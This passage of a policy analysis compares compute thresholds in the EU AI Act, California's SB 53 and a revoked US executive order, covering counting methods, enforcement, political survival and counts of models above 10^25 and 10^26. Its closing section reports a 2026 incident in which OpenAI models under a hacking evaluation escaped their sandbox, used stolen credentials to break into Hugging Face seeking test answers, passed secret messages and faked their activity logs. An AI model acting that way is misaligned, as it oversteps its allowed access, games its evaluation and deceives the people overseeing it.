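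The statute offers some support for each reading. The Legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", which favours the literal one. It also told courts to interpret the law liberally to achieve its purposes, which include tracking the most advanced models. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's note, describes the total as including modifications "applied to the model", but omits the statute's reference to the developer applying them, which is the source of the difficulty. If the original company makes the modification itself, SB 53 clearly adds 2 × 10^24 to its total.

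In the EU, the original company has had systemic-risk duties since well before the modification. The second company used about 2 percent of the original compute, far less than a third.

**The distilled model.** The Commission excludes the compute used to train the parent, but the private answers that the parent generates for the small model are synthetic data, so the compute used to generate them seems to count. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, a third of what training on one takes. A parent with a trillion active parameters would have to generate about 2.5 trillion tokens to use 5 × 10^24 operations and bring the small model's total to 10^25. That is roughly a sixth of the text that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. A company that bought the answers from a competitor's online service might not know how many parameters the parent has, so it would struggle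 to calculate this part of its total. The exclusion matters for safety because a distilled model can be much more capable than is typical for its compute.

**The biology model.** Executive Order 14110 is the only one of the rules that clearly covers this model, which was trained with six times the order's threshold for biological models. The order doesn't define training "primarily" on biological sequence data, but a model trained on nothing else qualifies. The model's training used more than the 10^23 operations that the Commission looks for in a general-purpose model, but the model can't generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission would still regard it as general-purpose if, exceptionally, it could do a wide range of tasks well. A model that only generates DNA and protein sequences very likely can't, and the Commission's examples of models that aren't general-purpose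 include chess and weather models trained with 10^24 operations. SB 53's threshold is more than 160 times the model's total.

### Who can check the total

Under each of these rules, the developer is the first to calculate the compute it used. The Commission leaves it to the developer's best judgement whether an estimate is within the permitted 30 percent margin of error, and expects the developer to document its assumptions and uncertainties. A company that reports 9 × 10^24 operations could therefore have used as many as 1.17 × 10^25 and still have made an acceptable estimate. If the estimate is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, that margin includes the 10^25 threshold, and the company has to use its judgement.

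SB 53 and the other American texts don't specify a margin of error or a method for counting compute. SB 53 excuses false statements about catastrophic risk and a company's safety framework if the company made them reasonably and in good faith. This exception doesn't expressly cover a company that miscounted and so published nothing, although the penalty depends on how serious the violation is.

The American government had the strongest means of checking. The Defense Production Act lets it issue subpoenas, inspect premises and records, and take sworn testimony. The reports on computing clusters would have given it a second source. A cluster at the reporting threshold can perform at most 8.6 × 10^24 operations a day, or about 5.2 × 10^26 in 60 days. If a company had reported only 5 × 10^25 for a 60-day run that used the whole cluster, the figure would have implied utilisation of about 10 percent,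 far below the usual 30 to 50. That would have given the bureau a good reason to ask for the records, though it wouldn't have proved the figure wrong.

The Commission has no equivalent register of clusters to compare with a developer's estimate. It can demand the assumptions behind that estimate, but evaluating the model would give only a rough idea of how much compute its training used. Companies that build products on a model can file a complaint with the AI Office, though they would rarely know how the developer had trained it. The Commission therefore depends heavily on the developer's own documents.

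California has the fewest ways to check a developer's count. It receives no compute totals from developers, and SB 53 doesn't create a power to demand training records, so the Attorney General would have to rely on the state's general powers of investigation or on evidence obtained after suing. An employee's tip is probably the most likely way for the state to learn that a company stayed under 10^26 only by miscounting. SB 53 protects safety staff who report violations only if they work for a frontier developer. Whether the company is one would be in dispute, so they might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

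The public usually can't see what companies report to regulators, so it has to rely on estimates by outsiders such as Epoch AI. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you’ve developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a news report on the Commission's guidelines, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 operations and another 126 that might be, so it was unsure about nearly 40 percent of the candidates.

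Outsiders also tend to know more about pre-training than about later stages, because developers often disclose a model's size but rarely how much compute they spent on reinforcement learning or synthetic data. In the first case, an outsider who estimated the pre-training perfectly would get 7 × 10^25 operations, 36 percent less than the company would have to report to the Commission.

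## Why the threshold lasted in the EU and California but not in Washington

Biden's threshold lasted 448 days before Trump revoked it. The European threshold has been law since August 2024 and the Californian one since September 2025, and both were still in force in early December 2026. There are five plausible explanations for the difference: the American rule was only an executive order, the other party won the White House, reporting was a burden, parts of the industry objected, and the legal basis was doubtful. All five were at least arguably true in Washington in January 2025, so we can't tell from the American case alone which of them mattered. Comparing it with other rules that use compute thresholds can help, though they don't all serve the same purpose.

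### How similar the three rules were

Washington's rule required companies to report, while crossing the European threshold creates a presumption and the Californian threshold only determines which companies the law covers.

The closest European equivalent to the American duty is the notification in Article 52. Like Biden's reports, it can reach the government before the model exists, and the developer doesn't need permission to continue training. But it contains much less, and it doesn't cover the security of the model weights or the results of red-team tests.

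The Commission can get most of this by other means. It can demand the results of the red-team tests that Article 55 requires. Companies that signed the safety chapter of the code of practice have also promised to send the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, so they have agreed to tell the AI Office much of what the US government could demand from them in 2024. The main exception is the location and size of their computing clusters.

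California has no real equivalent, since SB 53 doesn't require developers to report planned training runs.

It is also a little early to say that California's threshold has lasted. The state adopted 10^26 eight months after Washington dropped it, and on 2 December 2026 SB 53 was 429 days old, slightly younger than Biden's order was when Trump revoked it. SB 53 hasn't been through a change of government, because Newsom doesn't leave office until January 2027. The European threshold has been through a mild one, as voters elected a more right-wing Parliament in June 2024 and a new Commission took office that December under the same president.

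The table lists four other rules and bills that use 10^26. The last two entries come from Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

| | Threshold | Legal form | What it required | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Executive Order 14110** | 10^26 | Presidential order | Reports to the government | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| **Export rule on model weights** | 10^26 | Federal regulation | A licence to send weights abroad | Commerce abandoned it in May 2025 |
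| **EU AI Act** | 10^25 | EU regulation | Notice and safety duties | In force |
| **SB 1047** | 10^26 and $100 million | State bill | Safety measures, shutdown ability, audits | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| **SB 53** | 10^26 | State statute | Published safety documents, incident reports | In force |
| **Utah HB 286** | 10^26 | State bill | Published safety plans, incident reports | Died in the state Senate in 2026 |
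| **FRONTIER Act** | 10^26 | Federal bill | Federal rules that would displace some state rules | Not passed |

### Who could end each rule

A president can revoke an executive order by signing another one. Trump's Executive Order 14148 revokes 78 orders and memoranda, including Biden's AI order (Federal Register, 2025). Its opening section criticises diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism", and the order mentions AI only in the title of Biden's order. The same week, Eric Gastfriend of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation told Fortune (2025) that agencies had already frozen their work on Biden's AI policies.

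Repealing an act of Congress would have been much harder. Passing an AI law takes 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House, according to Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Repeal also takes 60 votes in the Senate. Republicans held 53 seats there in January 2025, so if Congress had written the reporting duty into law, Trump would have needed at least seven more senators to remove it. He could have tried to attach the repeal to a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority, but Senate rules limit those bills to taxing and spending.

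Some of the order's critics also thought it should have been a statute. In *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the free-market R Street Institute, criticizes the White House for trying "to make AI laws by executive decree".

Commerce never finished the regulation that would have made the reporting duty routine, and the fate of an export rule from the same bureau suggests that a finished regulation wouldn't have survived either. In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule mainly limited sales of advanced chips to most of the world, but it also controlled model weights for the first time. A company would generally have needed a licence to send the weights of a closed model (one whose weights the developer hasn't published)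 abroad if training had taken more than 10^26 operations.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the bureau announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. It said the rule would have burdened American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. These objections were mostly to the chip limits, and the compute threshold for model weights was dropped because it was in the same rule.

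This isn't a perfect test of what would have happened to a finished reporting rule. Congress has exempted export controls from most of the usual procedure for federal regulations, so the bureau could drop the export rule about as quickly as it had issued it. Repealing a reporting rule would probably have taken months. In the meantime, though, companies might not have reported much, because Trump's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) would have told Commerce to grant them every exemption the law allowed. A regulation is therefore only somewhat safer than an order when the president wants it gone, since he still doesn't need agreement from anyone outside the executive branch.

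Statutes can also be undone. Colorado passed a law in 2024 on AI in important decisions such as hiring and lending, with no compute threshold. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued, and the state rewrote the law before any court had ruled. Governor Jared Polis signed a lighter replacement based on notices in May 2026. The legislature had to vote again, as the theory about legal form predicts, but it did so within two years, and the same governor signed both laws.

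### The attempts to override SB 53

Trump's White House also wanted to get rid of state AI rules, and here it couldn't do so with a signature. That makes SB 53 a useful comparison, because the same president opposed both kinds of rule but had very different powers over them. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) gives much of the chronology:

- **July 2025.** The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from Trump's tax bill. A group of 40 state attorneys general had opposed the ban, including Republicans from Ohio, Tennessee and Utah, according to KSL's *AI regulation ban meets opposition from state attorneys general*.
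- **November 2025.** Trump asked Congress to put a similar ban in the annual defence bill. As Godoy (2025), in *Dozens of state attorneys general urge US Congress not to block AI*, reported, the attorneys general objected again, and Rob Bonta, who enforces SB 53, signed their letter.
- **December 2025.** Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to sue over state AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes his reason, that the country needs one federal standard instead of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes".
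- **June 2026.** Two House members, one from each party, released a draft that would have stopped states from enforcing laws on AI model development for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.
- **July 2026.** The Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which some state AI laws would give way to federal rules. Later that month, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act.

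Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act, the part that matters most for California, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, areas that cover most of SB 53. It is unclear whether duties already in force would count as new.

The bill then moved in California's favour. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. The *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes. Democrats had just won both chambers of the Congress that meets in January 2027.

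As of 2 December 2026, none of this had displaced SB 53. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that the country still had no comprehensive federal AI legislation and that the debate over federal preemption was unsettled. No court ruling against SB 53 appears to be public. On 18 November, California published recommendations for further AI safety legislation to close what it called a federal "gap", according to Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*.

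Trump ended Biden's threshold on his first day in office, while California's remained in place through well over a year of attempts against state laws. I think this is the best evidence that legal form explains why some thresholds lasted. SB 53 could still be removed, but only with the agreement of Congress, a court or California's legislature.

### The promise to repeal

The order's legal form made it easy to revoke but does not explain why Trump wanted to revoke it. He had been promising to do so almost since Biden signed it. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, he pledged to cancel the order and, in the same sentence, to ban the use of AI to censor Americans' speech (Washington Times, 2024). In their July 2024 platform, Republicans called the order dangerous and claimed that it "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology" (Defense One, 2024).

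The official reasons in January 2025 were similar. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025) criticizes "onerous and unnecessary government control" and "unnecessarily burdensome requirements", and calls for AI free from ideological bias. It also credits the order of 23 January with revoking Biden's order, but Trump had revoked it three days earlier. In June 2026, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) still described Biden's AI policies as "overreaching and harmful".

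None of these statements mentions 10^26 or compute. The complaint about ideology has little to do with section 4.2, which was about weapons, hacking and theft. It fits other parts of the order better, such as those on discrimination. The complaint about government control is more relevant, but section 4.2 didn't let the government stop or change a model. The threshold seems to have ended because it was part of a long order that Trump had promised to revoke as a whole.

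Some people did object to the threshold itself, though they weren't speaking for the campaign. Axios (2024) reported in February that an advocate named Horowitz was telling people in Washington that the order's compute threshold was too difficult to enforce. That is a weak objection to this rule, since Commerce had unusually strong means of checking a company's figures. The venture capital firm a16z argues more broadly that governments should regulate harmful uses of AI instead of the size of models, and that "any kind of threshold is made to be gamed".

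Academic critics were milder. AI as Normal Technology's *What the executive order means for openness in AI* doubts that a compute threshold can predict an individual model's risk, and notes that developers could design their models to avoid the reporting duty. But it accepts that the reports together could give the government a better picture of the risks, and it does not describe the duty as a serious threat to open models, all of which were then well below 10^26.

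Republicans probably don't object to the threshold in particular, since they keep proposing it. Utah representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, sponsored HB 286, which copied both of SB 53's numbers, 10^26 operations and $500 million of revenue. It passed a House committee with no votes against. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died there. Keith reports that Fiefia withdrew it and plans to bring it back. In June Fiefia beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5, so the bill doesn't seem to have hurt him with Republican voters.

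Party is too broad an explanation. A Democratic governor vetoed a bill with the 10^26 threshold, and Republicans in Utah and Congress have sponsored other bills that use it. The most consistent opponent of mandatory rules for developers has been Trump's White House, though its opposition has weakened. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the government directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its newest models, which led the company to cut off all users for a time. This was a much heavier intervention than asking for quarterly reports. The administration had come to accept federal power over AI models, but it selected models by their ability to carry out cyberattacks rather than by compute.

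The election still mattered a great deal. If the Democrats had kept the White House, the order would very likely have stayed in force and Commerce would probably have finished its rule.

### What crossing the threshold cost

The burden on companies does not explain which rules lasted. The EU's safety duties are by far the heaviest of the three and are still in place, while the US federal duty was the lightest and disappeared. By the Commerce Department's figures, the federal duty would have taken each company about 330 hours a year.

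The burden of the duties better explains what happened in California. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53, which had the same author and the same 10^26 threshold but much lighter duties. This is the closest these cases come to a controlled comparison, though other things had changed by the time he signed SB 53 in September 2025. He had an expert report to rely on, and Trump had revoked the federal order. Newsom had written in his veto message that a state law might be justified if Congress didn't act, so the end of the threshold in Washington may have helped it become law in California.

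Light duties weren't enough to save Utah's HB 286. Like SB 53, the bill required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, though it also required child protection plans for popular chatbots. The White House couldn't veto the bill, but it had more influence over a Republican majority leader in Utah than over Democrats in Sacramento.

### What companies asked for and what they got

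The largest AI companies didn't fight Biden's reporting duty very hard. Fifteen of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had already promised the White House in 2023 to test their models before release and share information about risks, so the order made some of their voluntary commitments compulsory. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had argued for a licensing system, which would have been far stricter. Axios reported that this idea alarmed open-source developers because they thought it would shut many of them out.

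Axios (2025) reported in January 2025 that the industry generally wanted a focus on specific risks and on how existing laws already apply to AI. Revocation gave most companies more than they had publicly asked for, since their trade associations had mainly complained about how often companies had to report.

Opposition in Europe came earlier and was louder. In June 2023, more than 150 executives from companies such as Siemens and Renault signed an open letter warning that the draft Act would make Europe less competitive. Mistral AI, a French start-up that trains its own models, argued for regulating uses instead of models, and the governments of France and two other countries later took a similar position. The compromise behind the 10^25 threshold gave these opponents part of what they wanted by exempting most models from the safety duties.

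In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the EU for a two-year pause on the AI Act's rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Commission refused, and the duties for models began that August. When the legislature later reopened the Act, it delayed only the high-risk rules, probably because they affect thousands of banks, hospitals and employers across Europe, while the 10^25 threshold affects a small group of mostly American developers, some of which had already promised to comply. The technical standards for high-risk systems were also late.

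Californian companies had more success, but in changing the duties rather than the threshold. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic concluded, after amendments, that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Some investors called the threshold in SB 1047 arbitrary and warned that it would cover start-ups. A year later Anthropic supported SB 53. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they already followed the European code or had a testing agreement with the federal government. The final law includes a narrower provision that lets the state accept compliance with a federal standard for incident reports.

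Business groups still opposed SB 53, but they won lighter duties and penalties through the amendments. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, blames technology industry lobbying for weakening the law. The 10^26 threshold stayed the same throughout.

Opposition from companies doesn't explain why some rules fell and others survived, because every rule had some companies against it. It better explains what the surviving rules contain. Industry groups also sometimes fail to stop a law. For example, the Computer & Communications Industry Association asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May 2026, but he signed it.

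### Legal authority

Biden's use of the Defense Production Act was open to challenge, and state officials made the same objection as think tanks. Utah Attorney General Sean Reyes and colleagues in other states argued in a letter that the act lets a president order production for military defence but not supervise the development of a new technology, according to the Utah Attorney General's summary.

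The Biden administration based the export rule on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which Commerce routinely restricts sensitive technology, so the rule had much firmer legal authority than the reporting duty. The Trump administration still dropped it four months after publication, so weak authority wasn't necessary for a threshold to be dropped. Nor can weak authority be shown to have contributed much to the repeal of the reporting duty, since no court ruled on the question and the stated reasons for repeal don't include it. Doubts among government lawyers might have slowed Commerce's reporting rule until it was too late to finish, but I know of no public evidence that they did.

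California's law may still face a legal challenge. According to a letter to the Commerce Department published by the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, Trump directed the Secretary of Commerce to evaluate state AI laws for their effect on interstate commerce and their consistency with the First Amendment. SB 53 works mainly by requiring companies to publish information, so a court would probably have to consider whether that is compelled speech.

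### What seven cases can't separate

The cases are consistent with the idea that those in power remove a threshold when they want it gone and don't need anyone else's agreement. Both conditions held in Washington for the reporting duty and the export rule, but at least one was missing in the EU and California.

Washington's two failures are too similar to separate the effect of legal form from that of the change of party. The same president ended both thresholds within four months, and both came from his predecessor, who belonged to the other party. To separate the two effects, we would need a threshold set by the executive branch that survived a hostile successor, or one set by statute that a hostile new government repealed, and we have neither yet. Colorado shows that a statute can be weakened without a change of governor, but its statute had no compute threshold, and lawsuits were pushing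 the state to act.

The other cases aren't independent of one another. SB 1047 very likely took its number from Biden's order, SB 53 took it from SB 1047, and HB 286 followed SB 53 closely. Newsom decided the outcome of two of the seven cases, and Trump's administration ended two more and opposed a third. The seven cases in the table are weaker evidence than they appear because they cover only about three political settings, and almost any explanation with two or three parts will fit three settings.

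The cases are more useful for ruling out explanations. The choice of 10^26 doesn't seem to have decided the outcome, since SB 1047 failed and SB 53 passed with the same number. The federal reporting duty imposed a light burden and the export rule had firm legal authority, but neither lasted.

Better tests may come soon. In January 2027 California gets its first new governor since the law passed, and a Democratic Congress will take up the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats at 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 they would need, and Trump could veto the bill if it passed. If it became law with its 10^26 threshold, that would be the first federal compute threshold that a later president couldn't revoke alone.

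## Which models have crossed 10^25 and 10^26

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations, only two of them above 10^26. It doesn't appear to have published a newer count, and developers rarely disclose their training compute, so estimates for 2026 rely on forecasts and a few public statements. In the most important statement, from December 2026, Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

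### The count up to mid-2025

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses Epoch AI's data for the earlier dates in this table. The mid-2025 row is Epoch AI's own list.

| Date | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 4 | 0 |
| End of 2024 | 24 | 0 |
| April 2025 | About 30 | 2 |
| Mid-2025 | 33, plus 22 that Epoch AI could not rule out | 2 |

The four models that crossed 10^25 in 2023 were probably OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and Inflection AI's Inflection-2. The first model above 10^26 was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Epoch AI estimates that training took 4.6 × 10^26 operations for Grok-3 and about 5 × 10^26 for its successor, Grok 4.

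The other model above 10^26 on the mid-2025 list is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 1.5 × 10^26 but thinks the true figure could be between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so the model may not have crossed the Californian threshold. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May, so it can't be one of the two models counted in April. Epoch AI must have lowered its estimate for one of those two, presumably OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which it puts at 6.4 × 10^25 in the later list.

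Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, even though it is newer and better. If the estimates for both models are right, GPT-5 is below 10^26 and is not a frontier model under SB 53. A graph that OpenAI published in late 2026 fits this. It shows how well the company's base models predict text before any later training. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while GPT-4.5 scores about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. That suggests GPT-4.5 had an unusually large pre-training run. The graph doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which would also count towards the legal total, so GPT-5 could have used more compute than its pre-training suggests.

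The 33 models come from 12 developers. OpenAI has eight, Google six and Anthropic five, and the other 14 belong to Meta, Mistral, xAI, Inflection, NVIDIA, Saudi Aramco and the Chinese companies Zhipu, ByteDance and Huawei. The number of companies matters more to a regulator than the number of models, because the regulator deals with companies and a company can reuse much of its compliance work across models.

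The list may also count what is legally one model more than once. Epoch AI leaves out variants built on a model it has already counted, but it lists OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 separately. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, has compared OpenAI's published figures for the three models' pre-training loss (the error in predicting text). The loss is about 0.904 for both GPT-4o and o1, and 0.902 for o3, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese-language news report. The similar figures suggest that OpenAI trained o1, and perhaps o3, on top of the same base model as GPT-4o. The European Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after pre-training as work on the same model, so it might count one or two models where the list has three.

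### How many of the 33 are guesses

Strictly speaking, almost all of the figures are outside estimates. Inflection-2 is the only model on the list whose compute Epoch AI took directly from the developer's announcement. But some estimates are much better founded than others:

- Nine are high-precision, mostly because the developer disclosed enough about the model's size, its training data or the hardware.
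- Fourteen are low-precision. They rely on the reported cost of training, on incomplete hardware details, or on the model's test scores.
- Ten are speculative, and eight of those have no figure at all. Epoch AI includes Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, because it performs well and Google has the chips for a run of that size.

So 24 of the 33, or 73 percent, have low-precision or speculative entries.

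Epoch AI estimated the compute of seven of the low-precision models from their benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fitted a curve relating compute to scores for models whose compute it knew, then read off the compute expected to produce each of the seven models' scores. When it tested the method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

That error can easily move a model across a legal threshold. Training Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 operations, but the method's estimate was 1.5 × 10^25. Training the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 took 6.3 × 10^24, and the estimate was 2.0 × 10^25. The AI Act would not presume that either model has systemic risk, but an outsider relying on test scores would have concluded that both were above the European threshold.

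The method also overestimates the compute of any developer that trains more efficiently than those whose models Epoch AI used to fit the curve. Epoch AI tried to limit this error by using only reference models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. The estimates for these seven models can't show whether compute tracks capability, because Epoch AI assumed that it does when making them.

A model on the list also does not necessarily have duties in Europe today. The AI Act covers only models on the EU market, and several of the Chinese ones may not be. Models that were on the EU market before August 2025, which include nearly everything on the list, have until August 2027 to comply. Llama 4 Behemoth was still in training when Epoch AI estimated its compute. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning thought it unclear whether video models such as OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo would count as general-purpose.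 The Commission's guidelines, published three months later, included text-to-video models.

### Forecasts to 2028

Kumar and Manning wanted to know how many models each threshold would capture if its number stayed fixed. Their forecast has four steps.

1. **Project the world's AI compute.** One estimate, based on expected chip production, had it growing by a factor of 3.4 a year. The historical growth in training compute was 6.3. They gave the first figure three times the weight of the second, which comes to about 4.1, and they acknowledge that the weighting is subjective.
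2. **Set aside a share for training released models.** They assumed 40 percent in 2025 and 2026, then 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models for users, to experiments and to other work.
3. **Choose the size of the largest run.** In each simulation the biggest model takes somewhere around 5 to 50 percent of that year's training compute. A low share means that many companies can afford a run of that size, so this choice affects the results a great deal.
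4. **Divide up the rest.** From 2017 to 2023, models of one size class received roughly ten times as much total compute as models a tenth as large. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of Gemini 1.0 Ultra took about 90 percent of everything. The simulation fills each size class with models until its compute runs out, then counts those above each threshold.

The table gives the median result of 1,000 simulations for the end of each year, with the range that contains 90 percent of the results in brackets.

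| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

More models cross a fixed compute threshold each year than the year before, because the largest training runs exceed it by a growing margin and more companies become able to reach it.

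Epoch AI's own forecast of May 2025 starts instead from investment in the largest computing cluster, the price of hardware and the number of notable models published each year. Epoch AI expected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. By 2030 it expected more than 200. Epoch AI had lowered its initial assumption about investment because it implied an unreasonably high demand for electricity in 2030.

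The two forecasts for the end of 2026 are close, but both use Epoch AI's database of notable models, which omits unannounced models and covers models well below the frontier poorly. The forecasts for 10^25 are therefore more likely to be too low as the frontier moves further past that threshold. Epoch AI also counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model, because DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further.

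Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every real count fell within the predicted range. This is a weaker test because they had fitted the model to data from those same years. For 2024 they predicted 23 models above 10^25, and Epoch AI found 24. This is better evidence because Kumar and Manning hadn't fitted the model to 2024, though they did set the size of that year's largest run to match the real one.

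Counts since then have been consistent with the forecast for 10^25. The total of 33 models known by mid-2025 was already within the range forecast for the end of that year, and adding all 22 uncertain ones would bring it to 55, still within the range. In April 2026 the press reported that tens more would probably pass 10^25 within months.

The forecast looks less secure at 10^26. Grok-3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 make three models in 2025, the bottom of the range, and Claude Opus 4 counts only if Epoch AI's speculative figure for it is right. Epoch AI had earlier calculated that the top models would pass 10^26 in 2024 if compute kept growing fourfold a year, but they did not pass it until February 2025. Nobody has published enough to show whether the total reached 12 by December 2026.

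### Anthropic's disclosure and Sacks's figure

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that people outside the company generally overestimate the compute used to train its Claude models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capability, and that a few took considerably less. He attributed many recent gains to better algorithms. IT之家 reports that Kaplan gave the same figure that day, but he also works for Anthropic, so this isn't independent confirmation.

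McCandlish didn't give a total for any model or explain what he had counted. The counting method could matter a good deal for a model near the threshold. SB 53 doesn't settle, for example, whether the compute used to generate private synthetic data counts.

His word "most" also implies that at least one Claude model released in 2026 exceeded 10^26. If so, Anthropic is a frontier developer under SB 53, but by its own figures it did not have to publish a transparency report for most of the models it released that year.

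Anthropic had reasons to say this even if it wasn't exactly right. It has been asking for a lower threshold since June, and the disclosure supports that request. The disclosure also makes the company look more efficient than its competitors. But AI companies usually keep these numbers secret, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing them put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage. He also expected a threshold of 10^25 to affect Anthropic more than most developers. A company trying to avoid regulation would be unlikely to volunteer that the existing law misses most of its products, so the general claim is probably true.

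It is hard to reconcile with a number that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had used four days earlier. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued against a threshold of 10^25 by saying it was about a hundred times below the roughly 10^27 operations of leading frontier models. The report doesn't name a model that took 10^27 or give a source for the number. The number is about where the old trend would have led, since Epoch AI's older analysis implied that the top models of 2026 would be above 10^27. It is also twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

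Sacks and McCandlish could both be right if other companies train with 10^27 operations while Anthropic trains comparable models with less than a tenth of that. McCandlish said that Anthropic believes it is more efficient than its competitors but that it can't see their training data. If the gap is that wide, the 10^26 threshold separates companies by training efficiency as well as by what their models can do, so a regulator would get reports on a competitor's model but none on a Claude model that matched it.

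Both men were also arguing for a policy. A high compute figure for leading models makes 10^25 look absurdly low, while a low figure makes 10^26 look too high. Until developers publish totals and explain what the totals include, neither claim can settle where the threshold should be.

### The Hugging Face breach

McCandlish also claimed that the 10^26 threshold had kept the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 outside regulation. He cited a California state review, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, published in November. If true, this would be the most serious known failure of a compute threshold, but California officials have explained the gap differently.

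The breach began while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally stop them switched off. According to *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a report by the public broadcaster KQED, the models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment. They found a previously unknown flaw in the one internal service that connected it to the outside, moved from machine to machine until they reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face with the help of stolen credentials, having reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test. The models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not yet released.

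SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report any of this to the state. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. He almost certainly meant the threshold for harm, because the breach didn't kill or injure anyone and did far less damage than the law calls catastrophic.

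The incident might still have been reportable under SB 53 as deception of the developer. Mission Local reports that OpenAI's agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. But the law excludes tests designed to provoke deception, and KQED reports that it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. This exclusion is more debatable than the harm test. OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking, so a lawyer could argue that it wasn't meant to provoke the agents to falsify their logs. The state would still have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

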